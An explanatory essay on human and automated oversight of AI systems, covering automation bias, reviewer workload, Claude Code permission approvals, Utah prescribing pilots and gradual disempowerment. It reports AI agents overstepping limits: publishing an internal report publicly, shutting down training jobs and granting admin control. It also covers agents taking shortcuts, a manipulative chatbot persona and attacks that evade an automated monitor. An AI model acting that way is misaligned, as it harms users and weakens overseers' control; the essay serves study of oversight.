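Training does not reliably prevent this. In another trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a model's suggestions contained planted errors. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat. Doctors follow bad advice from human experts about as readily as bad advice from AI, but a human expert's mistakes spread less widely because each expert advises far fewer people.

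### Does using AI make people lose skills?

People who rely on AI may also become worse at working without it. In a 2025 study of four Polish endoscopy centers, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the centers introduced AI. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI. The study covered 1,443 procedures but did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in the patients or some other trend could explain part of the drop.

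A larger study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least five millimeters in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% after it was removed. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had AI. Once the researchers accounted for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI period than before it.

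The results may differ because the Polish centers kept AI in routine use, so their doctors may have come to expect its help, while the Norwegian doctors knew it was gone. Neither study shows what happens to someone who relies on AI for ten years, or to a trainee who never learns to work without it.

### How much can one person check?

Even a skilled, careful reviewer has limited time. Suppose an analyst supervises ten agents, each of which writes twelve 2,000-word reports a day. Reading all 120 reports at 240 words a minute would take almost 17 hours. If a proper check takes 20 minutes and the analyst has five hours a day for checking, they can check 15 of them.

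Suppose two of each day's 120 reports contain a serious error, and the analyst spots 80% of the errors in the reports they check. Over 20 working days, they will find about four of the 40 errors. If those four are similar, the analyst may see a pattern and correct the agents' instructions, but the other 36 errors will already have gone out. If the analyst instead checks the 15 reports that software ranks as riskiest each day, and those contain half of the errors, they will find about 16. Faulty reports that the software ranks lower will mostly go out unread.

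Reading an AI agent's finished report may not be enough to supervise its work. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, studied a computational biology laboratory where researchers test agents on ordinary scientific tasks. Some agents appeared to succeed, but closer inspection showed they had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. To find such problems, a reviewer has to check the agent's steps as well as its conclusion. Passi and Singh also warn that very reliable agents can be harder to supervise than unreliable ones, because people stop expecting errors.

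### How people approve and interrupt agents

People supervise Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, differently as they gain experience. By default, early versions asked for permission before each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent work without asking in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between user messages), compared with 5% for new users.

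Anthropic concludes that experienced users replace step-by-step approval with active monitoring. This is plausible, but users who stayed for 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start. Interruptions also don't always mean that a user caught an error. About a third of them supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Among businesses using Anthropic's models through its API, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones, where checking is harder.

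Later evidence casts more doubt on step-by-step approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. To test how carefully people read these requests, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

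An automated check blocked 89.0% of the same commands, and adding the testers' decisions would have raised that only to 89.6%. The check blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers caught six that it had allowed. Although Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, and people might take more care with their own files than with a test project, the gap is very large.

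In August 2026, Anthropic began making the automated check the default for many customers. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that companies will invest in controlling AI, but most of the control here comes from another AI system. The default also creates another monoculture, since all these customers rely on the same check. In a test, the improved check still missed 7% of the attacks designed by Apollo Research.

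Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users see a plan before the work begins, and it describes all of the work, so they can compare it with what they wanted. Reviewing one plan carefully may be better oversight than quickly approving 50 actions later.

### Loosening supervision in stages

Utah is testing whether a regulator can reduce human review as evidence builds up. On October 5, 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI prescribes creams and other topical treatments for mild to moderate acne. The AI must choose from treatments approved in advance. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

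- A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out.
- For about 500 more patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them daily.
- After that, a doctor reviews a sample each week.

The early stages are small enough to miss rare problems. If doctors find no harmful prescriptions among the first 100 patients, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3%. After 600 patients with none, they could rule out a rate above about 0.5%. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier cases. If that rate holds, as many as 20 patients in the second stage could get a treatment the reviewing doctor would not have chosen. The doctor would find this out a day later, which is probably soon enough for an acne cream.

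Utah applies stricter rules when mistakes could do more harm. AI tools usually have to reach a set rate of agreement with clinicians before supervision loosens, and a tool that misses its target cannot advance, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Legion Health, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests, which doctors review in advance, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which they review afterward, according to the office.

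Automation bias could undermine these targets. A doctor who approves everything without reading it would agree with the AI 100% of the time, so the AI would advance to lighter supervision. Regulators could reduce this risk by having doctors choose a treatment before they see the AI's recommendation, at least for some patients. They would also need to repeat the early stages after a major update, since the new version might behave differently.

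Doctors have objected to how Utah runs these pilots. In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended immediately suspending an earlier pilot, in which Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions, and complained that the state had not consulted it. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board now has a working group that reviews proposals. Utah has also tightened Doctronic's agreement, so that supervision loosens only after 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs, instead of 250 in total.

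The consumer group Public Citizen objects to the staged design itself. Its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) warns that human review becomes occasional instead of continuous. Every prescription still carries a licensed doctor's name, even if no doctor saw it before it went out. Passi and Singh use the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. A doctor who reviews only a weekly sample could be in that position.

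### The strike on a school in Minab

Human approval is hardest to evaluate in war, where decisions are fast, secret and irreversible. The US-Israeli war on Iran began on February 28, 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled military system from the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

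Press reports that cite US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, June 2026).

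A strike rate of a thousand targets in 24 hours cannot by itself show whether anyone had time to check them properly. That is one target every 86 seconds, but twenty teams working around the clock would have had about 29 minutes for each, and officers may have prepared many of the targets before the war.

Amodei's point about the final decision doesn't settle the matter either. If the intelligence was outdated, a person relying on it could have thought carefully and still been wrong to approve the strike. If officials ignored warnings, part of the problem was how they responded to information they already had. Both could have happened without AI, although AI may have increased the number of decisions people had to make. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, and the business incentives they describe offer little protection to people who are not the system's customers.

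### Who reviews AI's work inside the labs?

In lab-centered development, the people supervising AI understand it unusually well, but they face the same shortage of time. AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs and does a growing share of their research. Anthropic staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025, but only 3.3 times in December. The agent's success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled over the same period, so staff may have intervened less partly because they had less to correct.

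Anthropic also uses the automated check by default for its own work with Claude Code, and it gives three examples of actions the check stopped. In one, Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website. In another, it tried to shut down programs across a large computing system, which would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. In the third, someone asked for permission to view billing records and Claude tried to grant full administrative control. These examples show that serious mistakes happen and that the check can catch them, but not how many it misses.

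People could not do all this checking. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts in Anthropic's search for security incidents. At one minute each, a person would need about 77 years of full-time work to review them. But an agent and a reviewer that run on the same model may miss the same problems. A lab can reduce this risk by using a different company's model for some reviews and by having people examine a random sample of what the AI approved. Outsiders would need access to the records to tell whether the lab does either.

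### What makes a human reviewer useful

Human reviewers add a real check only if they have enough time, skill, independent information and power to refuse. Organizations can improve each of these.

How much time a person has to review each decision depends on how many decisions reach them. An agency can send caseworkers only the risky or unusual cases, plus a small random sample of the rest, and set a daily limit on how many they review. When the queue exceeds that limit, the agent should slow down so that caseworkers don't have to read faster.

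People need to practice without AI to keep their skills. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often because it was concerned that they relied too much on automation. Caseworkers could likewise decide some claims from start to finish without AI. This practice costs money every month, but its benefit appears only when the AI fails, so a manager under pressure may cut it first.

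Independent information comes from a source other than the AI agent. A caseworker who sees only the agent's summary, "income over limit", cannot tell that the income was back wages. The caseworker needs the pay records and, preferably, a way to call the claimant. Such local knowledge is broad integration's clearest advantage over lab-centered development, but people can use it only if the agency gives them the means.

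People who have the power to refuse an AI's recommendation also need protection from the consequences of refusing. An agency that judges caseworkers by how many claims they close will discourage them from stopping one. Sánchez notes that a doctor could also be legally liable for rejecting a correct AI recommendation or for following a wrong one. Recording the reasons for each choice would help protect doctors who disagree with the AI and would show hospitals how often they disagree.

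Managers can find out whether the review works by planting errors. Airports, for example, insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. The benefits agency could add 20 wrong decisions to its caseworkers' queue each month and remove them before they reach any claimant. If the caseworkers caught only three, the agency would know it could not count on them to catch the agent's real mistakes.

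## Does spreading AI widely bring in more people's values and judgment?

Supporters of broad integration expect that wide access to AI will bring in people's values as well as their local knowledge. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has made a prominent case for this.

### Zuckerberg's argument

Zuckerberg published an early version, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, on July 30, 2025. He wanted everyone to have a personal superintelligence, an AI system with more than human ability, to help them pursue their own goals. He also wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. In August 2026 he turned this vision into an argument about safety, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*:

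1. People's values conflict, so any single superintelligent system would have to favor some people's values and could not serve everyone.
2. People and institutions with competing interests and similar power check one another.
3. Everyone should therefore have a superintelligent agent that works for their own goals, so that no company, government or AI system can dominate the rest.

In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he said that centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks other people discuss.

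The claim about values is true, but less follows from it than Zuckerberg suggests. No system can satisfy everyone about religion, speech or how to raise children, but it doesn't need to if it leaves most such questions to its users and enforces only a short list of rules. Meta plans something similar, with agents that follow their owners' goals within "important legal and safety boundaries". Somebody still has to draw those boundaries. Roy Austin (2026), Meta's former vice president of civil rights, asks in *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* what happens when users value bullying or misinformation, or want help oppressing a whole community. People who disagree about values will also disagree about these limits, and Meta would set them for its own agents.

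The claim about rivals depends on conditions that Zuckerberg mostly takes for granted. Rivals can check each other if each can see what the other is doing and they can settle disputes through courts, elections or regulators. Otherwise they may fight, or cooperate at someone else's expense. Suppose two landlords each have an agent that loyally seeks the highest rent. The agents might compete for tenants, but they might also find that both landlords earn more if neither cuts the rent.

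### If everyone had a superintelligent lawyer

Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when they were in the wrong. If everyone had one, he says, justice would be fairer than it is now, when one side often has far more skill and money.

The housing benefit example supports him. Of the 300 people wrongly rejected each month, only 30 appeal. If every claimant had an agent that knew the law and could draft an appeal, perhaps 200 would appeal, and the agency could hardly miss the pattern. This would strengthen human oversight by people outside both the agency and the lab.

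It works because the claimants are right and only need help to prove it. Other disputes depend on how much work each side can afford. Zuckerberg promises free versions, but he also plans to auction extra computing power. A landlord who could pay for 100 times as much legal research as a tenant might still have an unfair advantage. And if both sides' AI lawyers ran on a model that got the housing law wrong, neither side would notice the error.

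In his similar cybersecurity example, one person with superintelligent hacking skills could break into almost anything, but if everyone had those skills, people would use them to find and repair weaknesses. He cites Hugging Face, which relied on open models to repair its systems after a security incident.

Defenders have some advantages, since they can read their own code and repair it before anyone attacks. But an attacker needs only one weakness. Suppose an organization runs 100 programs, each with one serious flaw, and its AI repairs each flaw 99% of the time. There is a 63% chance that at least one flaw remains. An attacker with the same AI might miss that flaw too, but can keep looking for months. Many small organizations also have old software that nobody maintains, whatever tools are available.

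Zuckerberg partly accepts this. He writes that defenders must always have more power and resources than bad actors, and sometimes better models. He also proposes that labs give the government unfinished versions of new models, so that engineers can protect critical systems before the models are released. This plan is sensible, but it depends on giving defenders a head start, and his thought experiment assumes that everyone has the same tools.

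### A system that outweighs everyone else

Zuckerberg himself raises the most serious problem for the argument. He writes that a self-improving AI system might learn to get at least 100 times as much intelligence out of the same electricity. It could then outweigh everyone else combined. If nobody else had the improvement, it would need only about 1% of the world's computing power to match the other 99%.

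He considers two ways to prevent this. Several labs might reach self-improvement at about the same time, so that their systems could check each other, though he doubts anyone can count on those systems to be benevolent. He mainly proposes that Meta, other labs and cloud companies build enough computing capacity to stay competitive in self-improvement while devoting "the significant majority" of it to people's own goals.

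By Zuckerberg's own figures, people could direct 98% of the hardware and still have less effective power than a system running on the other 2%, unless the labs quickly shared that system's improvements with everyone. The balance of power would then depend on a few labs choosing to share their greatest advantage. His plan therefore requires much the same trust in the benevolence of the powerful that he objects to in lab-centered development.

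Critics also doubt that people could control such systems at all. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) includes a reply from Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. Aguirre noted that AI models, including Meta's, had recently hacked other companies at least three times, and asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable. He wants governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI development and favors AI tools that people can control. The newsletter Platformer objects that Zuckerberg redefines AI safety as a question of who holds power, when the more worrying possibility is that nobody controls the systems.

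Zuckerberg argues that people will not adopt agents they don't trust, so if billions of people use and scrutinize personal agents, the companies must have solved the problem of making those agents serve their users. But people often trust systems they have not checked, as Claude Code's users do when they approve nearly every permission request. Wide adoption is decent evidence that an agent has few faults its users can see, but much weaker evidence that it has few faults they can't see.

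### Who would control everyone's agent?

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long argued for decentralized AI, shares Zuckerberg's goal but disagrees with his plan. As Shimabukuro (2026) recounts, Goertzel distinguishes a balance of power among a system's users from a balance of power over the system itself. If everyone's agent runs on Meta's computers under Meta's licenses, users may be able to check one another's power but not Meta's.

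Two researchers in Singapore, Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano and Brendan Luyt, make a similar point in a reply for the Lowy Institute. They recall that in 2015 Zuckerberg defended subsidized access to Facebook in poorer countries as a way to give everyone useful tools and information. They think Facebook itself benefited most, by gaining new markets. UN investigators later documented Facebook's role in spreading hate speech in Myanmar. Trajano and Luyt argue that rapid expansion with poor moderation made such harms possible on a large scale, though they don't blame subsidized access itself.

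Meta has a commercial interest in the argument. It has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it would gain if policymakers saw its rivals' closed models as the greater danger. On the day the essay appeared, Meta also announced an open model, Muse Glimmer. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agrees with Zuckerberg that open models matter, but says only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's. Austin notes that Meta is spending tens of millions of dollars against political candidates who support AI regulation, which is hard to reconcile with a call for people to check powerful companies. He also doubts the public should trust a free assistant if advertisers can pay to influence its recommendations.

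None of this makes the argument wrong, and Zuckerberg does offer some limits on his power. Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. But he describes Meta as a founder-controlled company, and a founder who controls the shareholder vote can usually replace directors. He also promises a private mode in which even Meta can't see what an agent does for its owner. This would protect users from Meta but also remove the kind of central records that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic used to find several of their models' worst errors.

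### AI systems that audit one another

Evans and colleagues also want competing AI systems to check each other, but they would have institutions run the checks. Governments would use AI systems built around public values such as fairness and due process to examine the systems of companies and of other branches of government. Companies would use their own systems to examine the government's. For example, a labor department's AI could check whether a company's hiring software disadvantages a particular group, and a court's AI could check whether an agency's risk assessments are constitutional.

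Institutions address a weakness in Zuckerberg's plan because they can collect evidence that no individual has. A labor department could use its legal powers to examine 50,000 applications for jobs at a company for signs of unfair treatment, and could order the company to stop. Evans and colleagues expect people to hold many of the roles in such institutions. They compare the institutions to a courtroom, where the duties of a judge or juror stay the same whoever holds the role.

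However, an auditor may miss the audited system's mistakes if the two are alike. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge 39 models' answers to difficult questions without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of the answers from a more accurate Meta model.

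Shared mistakes explain part of this. If the judge would give the same wrong answer as the model it is judging, it marks that answer as correct. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable, so the problem could grow just as people come to rely more on AI auditors. A labor department could reduce this problem by testing its auditor on cases where investigators already know discrimination took place.

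### The Plurality view

Evans and colleagues call their approach a "plurality model" and cite *Plurality* (2024), a book by the economist Glen Weyl, Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang and a large group of contributors. Weyl and Tang want technology that helps people work together across their differences. They reject both rule by experts with powerful AI and a future in which technology frees individuals from collective institutions. Zuckerberg's plan resembles that future because it gives each person a stronger agent but few new ways to make decisions together.

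In 2015, Taiwanese civic groups used an online tool called Polis to discuss how the government should regulate Uber. Participants write short statements and vote on other people's, but they can't reply to one another, which discourages arguments. The software groups people who vote alike and highlights the statements that win support in every group. In the Uber discussion, these included demands for insurance and properly licensed drivers, and the government drew on them in its new rules.

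Polis turns separate opinions into a public result that officials have to answer, though they can still reject it, and the people who take part may differ from those who don't. Wide use of AI doesn't produce such a result on its own. Ten thousand people may each tell a chatbot that the housing benefit rules are unfair, but they don't learn that the others agree, and the agency hears from none of them.

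### Do many users mean many views?

Broad integration should improve judgment if people bring different knowledge to a problem and make different mistakes. Monoculture weakens this benefit, because people who consult the same model may all receive the same mistake. Using models from different companies may not solve this, because those models are more alike than one might expect.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer. On a leaderboard with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and about 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

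Random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people choose them too. Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation gives a better idea of the practical effect. Each firm used AI to rank the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, 0.3% would have received no interview. When each firm picked one of the available models at random, about 20% received none.

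Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, and 20 careful human recruiters might have rejected them too. But an applicant whom one model underrates is likely to be underrated at other firms as well. If all 20 firms used one model, they would all interview the same quarter of applicants, and the other 75% would get no interviews at any of them.

#### Similar answers to open questions

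Questions with no right answer should leave more room for variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, which were based on what real users had asked. They used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the most similar. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request averaged above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from Alibaba wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

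Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute what these numbers show in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they can score as similar even when their ideas differ. In Jiang and colleagues' data, they found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs with different ideas still scored above 0.8. The original study also had no human answers for comparison. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river, but people have made that comparison since ancient Greece.

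This criticism weakens the original claim but doesn't refute it. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, and Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the river metaphor dominates. Kim and colleagues also cite Wenger and Kenett (2025), who did compare models with people and found that on creative tasks, models' answers resembled each other much more than people's answers did.

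Users can get more variety by asking for it. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to avoid clichés or to reject the most obvious metaphor, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of different ideas did not rise significantly, and most people will probably never add such an instruction, so the provider's default matters more than what an expert user could achieve.

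Jiang and colleagues suspect that models may resemble each other partly because developers train them on similar data, including text that other models wrote. Zuckerberg also wants US policy to protect distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's output. Distillation helps smaller developers compete, but it could also spread the stronger model's mistakes and habits to all their models.

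### What five reviewers are worth

Suppose the benefits agency has five AI systems review every decision and follows the majority. Each system gives the wrong verdict 20% of the time. The value of having five depends on whether they tend to be wrong about the same claims.

Correlation measures how closely reviewers' errors are linked, on a scale where 0 means that one reviewer's errors don't help predict another's and 1 means that they always err together. The correlation would be 0.4, for example, if all five systems reached the same verdict for the same reason on 40% of claims and each judged the rest independently.

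| Five reviewers | Majority is wrong | All five are wrong | Claims out of 10,000 that all five get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 5.8% | 0.03% | 3 |
| Correlation of 0.4 | 11.5% | 8.0% | 802 |
| Identical errors | 20% | 20% | 2,000 |

A unanimous verdict from five independent AI reviewers would almost never be wrong. But if their errors had a correlation of 0.4, all five would be wrong about one claim in 12, and an official who saw them agree would have little reason to look further.

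A formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent reviewers. For k reviewers whose errors have an average correlation of r, that number is k / (1 + (k − 1)r). Five reviewers with a correlation of 0.4 count as 5 / 2.6, or about 1.9. Adding more reviewers helps very little, since even an unlimited number would count as only 1 / 0.4, or 2.5.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. The majority was right 72% of the time, compared with the 94% that Kohli's simulation predicted for independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

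A different company's model may therefore be a weaker check than it seems. In each of the three most similar pairs in Kohli's test, the two models came from different companies, and Anthropic's and Google's models were the closest. People did better, and Kohli estimates that ten human judges would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, depending on the test. The comparison may somewhat overstate people's advantage, because the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 human judges had chosen. It still suggests that an agency with five AI reviewers might gain more from adding one well-informed caseworker than from adding a sixth model.

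### Choosing a product and shaping it

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people respond to an organization that lets them down. They can leave for a competitor, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Wide access to AI mostly gives people exit, since a user who dislikes one chatbot can try another.

Customers can put pressure on a lab by leaving, and the return of GPT-4o showed that a lab will reverse a decision when enough of them object. But switching works only if another product offers what people want, and it won't help if the leading models share the same fault. Many people affected by AI also aren't customers, so they can't switch. For example, a housing agency chooses the model that decides claims, and a claimant can't take their claim to another agency that uses a better one.

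Open weights let organizations leave a provider, and also retrain a model around their own language and priorities. Trajano and Luyt point to SEA-LION, a family of models that a Singaporean program develops around Southeast Asian languages and cultures. They argue that making AI available to everyone is not enough if it still reflects the assumptions of the countries where most of its data comes from. However, several versions of SEA-LION start from open-weight models trained by larger companies such as Google and Meta, so they may keep some of those models' faults.

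### How labs have asked the public

Labs have also tried to involve the public more directly. In 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. A "constitution" here is a list of principles that a model uses during training to criticize and revise its own answers. About 1,000 Americans used Polis to propose and vote on principles, submitting 1,127 statements and casting 38,252 votes.

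The resulting constitution shared about half of its ideas with the one Anthropic had written, and put more weight on objectivity and accessibility. A small model that Anthropic trained on it performed as well as a comparison model on language and mathematics and showed less social bias. The effect on Anthropic's products was modest. Anthropic had chosen the method and decided what to keep from the results, and in 2024 it used this research to add a principle about respecting disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

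#### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the company describes how it compared the document with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries:

1. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 requests on sensitive subjects, with four possible answers to each. They ranked the answers and explained their choices.
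2. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec.
3. Researchers and AI systems looked for places where the two rankings differed and proposed changes to the Spec.
4. OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which changes to make.

People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the proposed changes, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the changes covered political content.

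A random sample of a thousand people can estimate average opinion to within about three percentage points, even for a product with more than a billion users. The sample's makeup is a bigger problem than its size, because everyone had to read English and about a third lived in the United States. The other 18 countries had an average of about 37 participants each, which would give a margin of error of about 16 points per country even with random selection. An average across countries can also hide a group that strongly disagrees.

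OpenAI also chose the requests, so participants could say which answer about politics they preferred, but not whether a model should decide benefit claims at all. It did not ask them to approve the final wording, and it acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what they meant. There was good reason for some internal review, because a person who judges one political message at a time may not consider what happens when a model writes millions of them.

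#### The Model Spec of October 2026

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values: models should follow what people intend, limit harm, be honest and open, help people make their own choices, and act with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

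*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the practical changes to the spec as small. The priority order of instructions stayed essentially the same, with OpenAI's own rules at the top. A new section requires models to support human oversight, correction and shutdown, and to report signs that oversight has failed. OpenAI also removed passages that told models to love humanity and be curious. Mowshowitz regrets this because he considers love of humanity and curiosity real values, while OpenAI had treated them as matters of style.

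Users can override many of the Spec's defaults by telling the model what they want, but they can't override OpenAI's highest-priority rules. The public has the least say over those rules, even though that is where it most needs one. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 survey report that the higher the priority of the rules a public proposal addressed, the less likely it was to adopt the proposal.

In March 2026, OpenAI said it was still investing in collective alignment to help keep people in control of how AI behaves. A lab could go further by choosing a few important questions, such as how a model should discuss elections, and letting a randomly selected panel hear from experts, debate and decide. The lab would have to promise in advance either to adopt the panel's answer or to publish its reasons for refusing and let an outside body rule on the refusal. Neither Anthropic in 2023 nor OpenAI in 2025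 made such a promise.

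## Does broad integration lead to gradual disempowerment?

A lab can ask people how its models should behave, but much of people's influence over institutions comes from being needed. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose this influence little by little as AI takes over what they contribute, even if no AI system ever rebels. The argument has five main steps:

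1. Companies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's labor, spending and consent.
2. Competition pushes organizations to replace those contributions with AI once AI is cheaper or better.
3. Votes, laws and consumer choices may not be enough to keep institutions serving people they no longer need.
4. Losses of influence in the economy, culture and the state make one another worse.
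5. In the end, people lack the means to reverse the change.

### Work and spending

Kulveit and colleagues give the example of buying coffee. Farmers, drivers and baristas are paid to supply it, and the customer can afford it because someone pays for the customer's own work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and pay for labor makes up about 60%. If companies replaced most workers with AI, people would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

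Gradual disempowerment could happen without anyone intending it. A company that has a person check every decision may lose business to one whose AI sets prices and orders supplies immediately. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers, but face few equivalents for AI. Expectations could speed up the change. If students expect AI to do most accounting, fewer will train as accountants, and firms will need AI sooner.

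People could lose influence while getting richer. Suppose the economy grew tenfold while household spending only doubled. Households would live better, but their share of the economy would fall from 70% to 14%, and most production would serve other buyers, such as companies building data centers. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

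### Ideas and tastes

Ideas have also depended on people to survive. The Shakers, an American religious group that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the 19th century and have only a few today. A practice that shrinks its community usually becomes less common, which limits the harm it can do. This limit would weaken if AI systems wrote, recommended and responded to most of the content in circulation.

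Kulveit and colleagues describe a small early case of a chatbot's behavior spreading to other models. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, manipulative personality called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text became training data for later models. Users could then bring out similar behavior in other companies' models with a few lines of instructions. The harm was minor, but the behavior spread partly because models could reproduce it easily.

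Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, considers culture the most dangerous place to lose influence because people may not notice the loss. People whose tastes have changed will judge the new culture by those new tastes, whereas they would know if they had lost a job. This is plausible but hard to test, because users could be content in both a healthy culture and a captured one. Researchers would need measures other than contentment, such as how much widely read work people still write themselves.

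### Taxes, soldiers and oil money

Governments have historically needed their citizens' taxes, military service and work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need encouraged states to provide schools and extend political rights. Officials can also refuse orders. If a minister told the benefits agency to reject claims from districts that vote for the opposition, a caseworker could refuse or call a newspaper. An AI agent might carry out the order, and perhaps nobody else would see the instruction.

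A government with enough oil money needs its people less. It can pay for services without asking citizens for much (Saudi Arabia, for example, does not tax salaries), and it can buy the loyalty of the army and powerful families. Kulveit and colleagues expect a similar effect if most tax revenue comes from AI companies' profits. Citizens would have less to withhold, so the government would lose less by ignoring them.

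The comparison with oil states is useful but does not prove the point. Norway was a stable democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one while continuing to tax its citizens' incomes. In a 2011 study that followed countries over many decades, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. The institutions a country has before the money arrives seem to matter a great deal. But oil states still need people to staff their offices and armies, and AI could reduce that need too.

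### How the losses could reinforce each other

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the market can influence the state, and the state can influence voters, so people may not be able to rely on the state to protect them from the market or on voters to protect them from the state. Tobacco companies, for instance, used their money for decades to shape both laws and public attitudes. AI companies could use growing profits to oppose limits on replacing workers, then earn more from the resulting policies.

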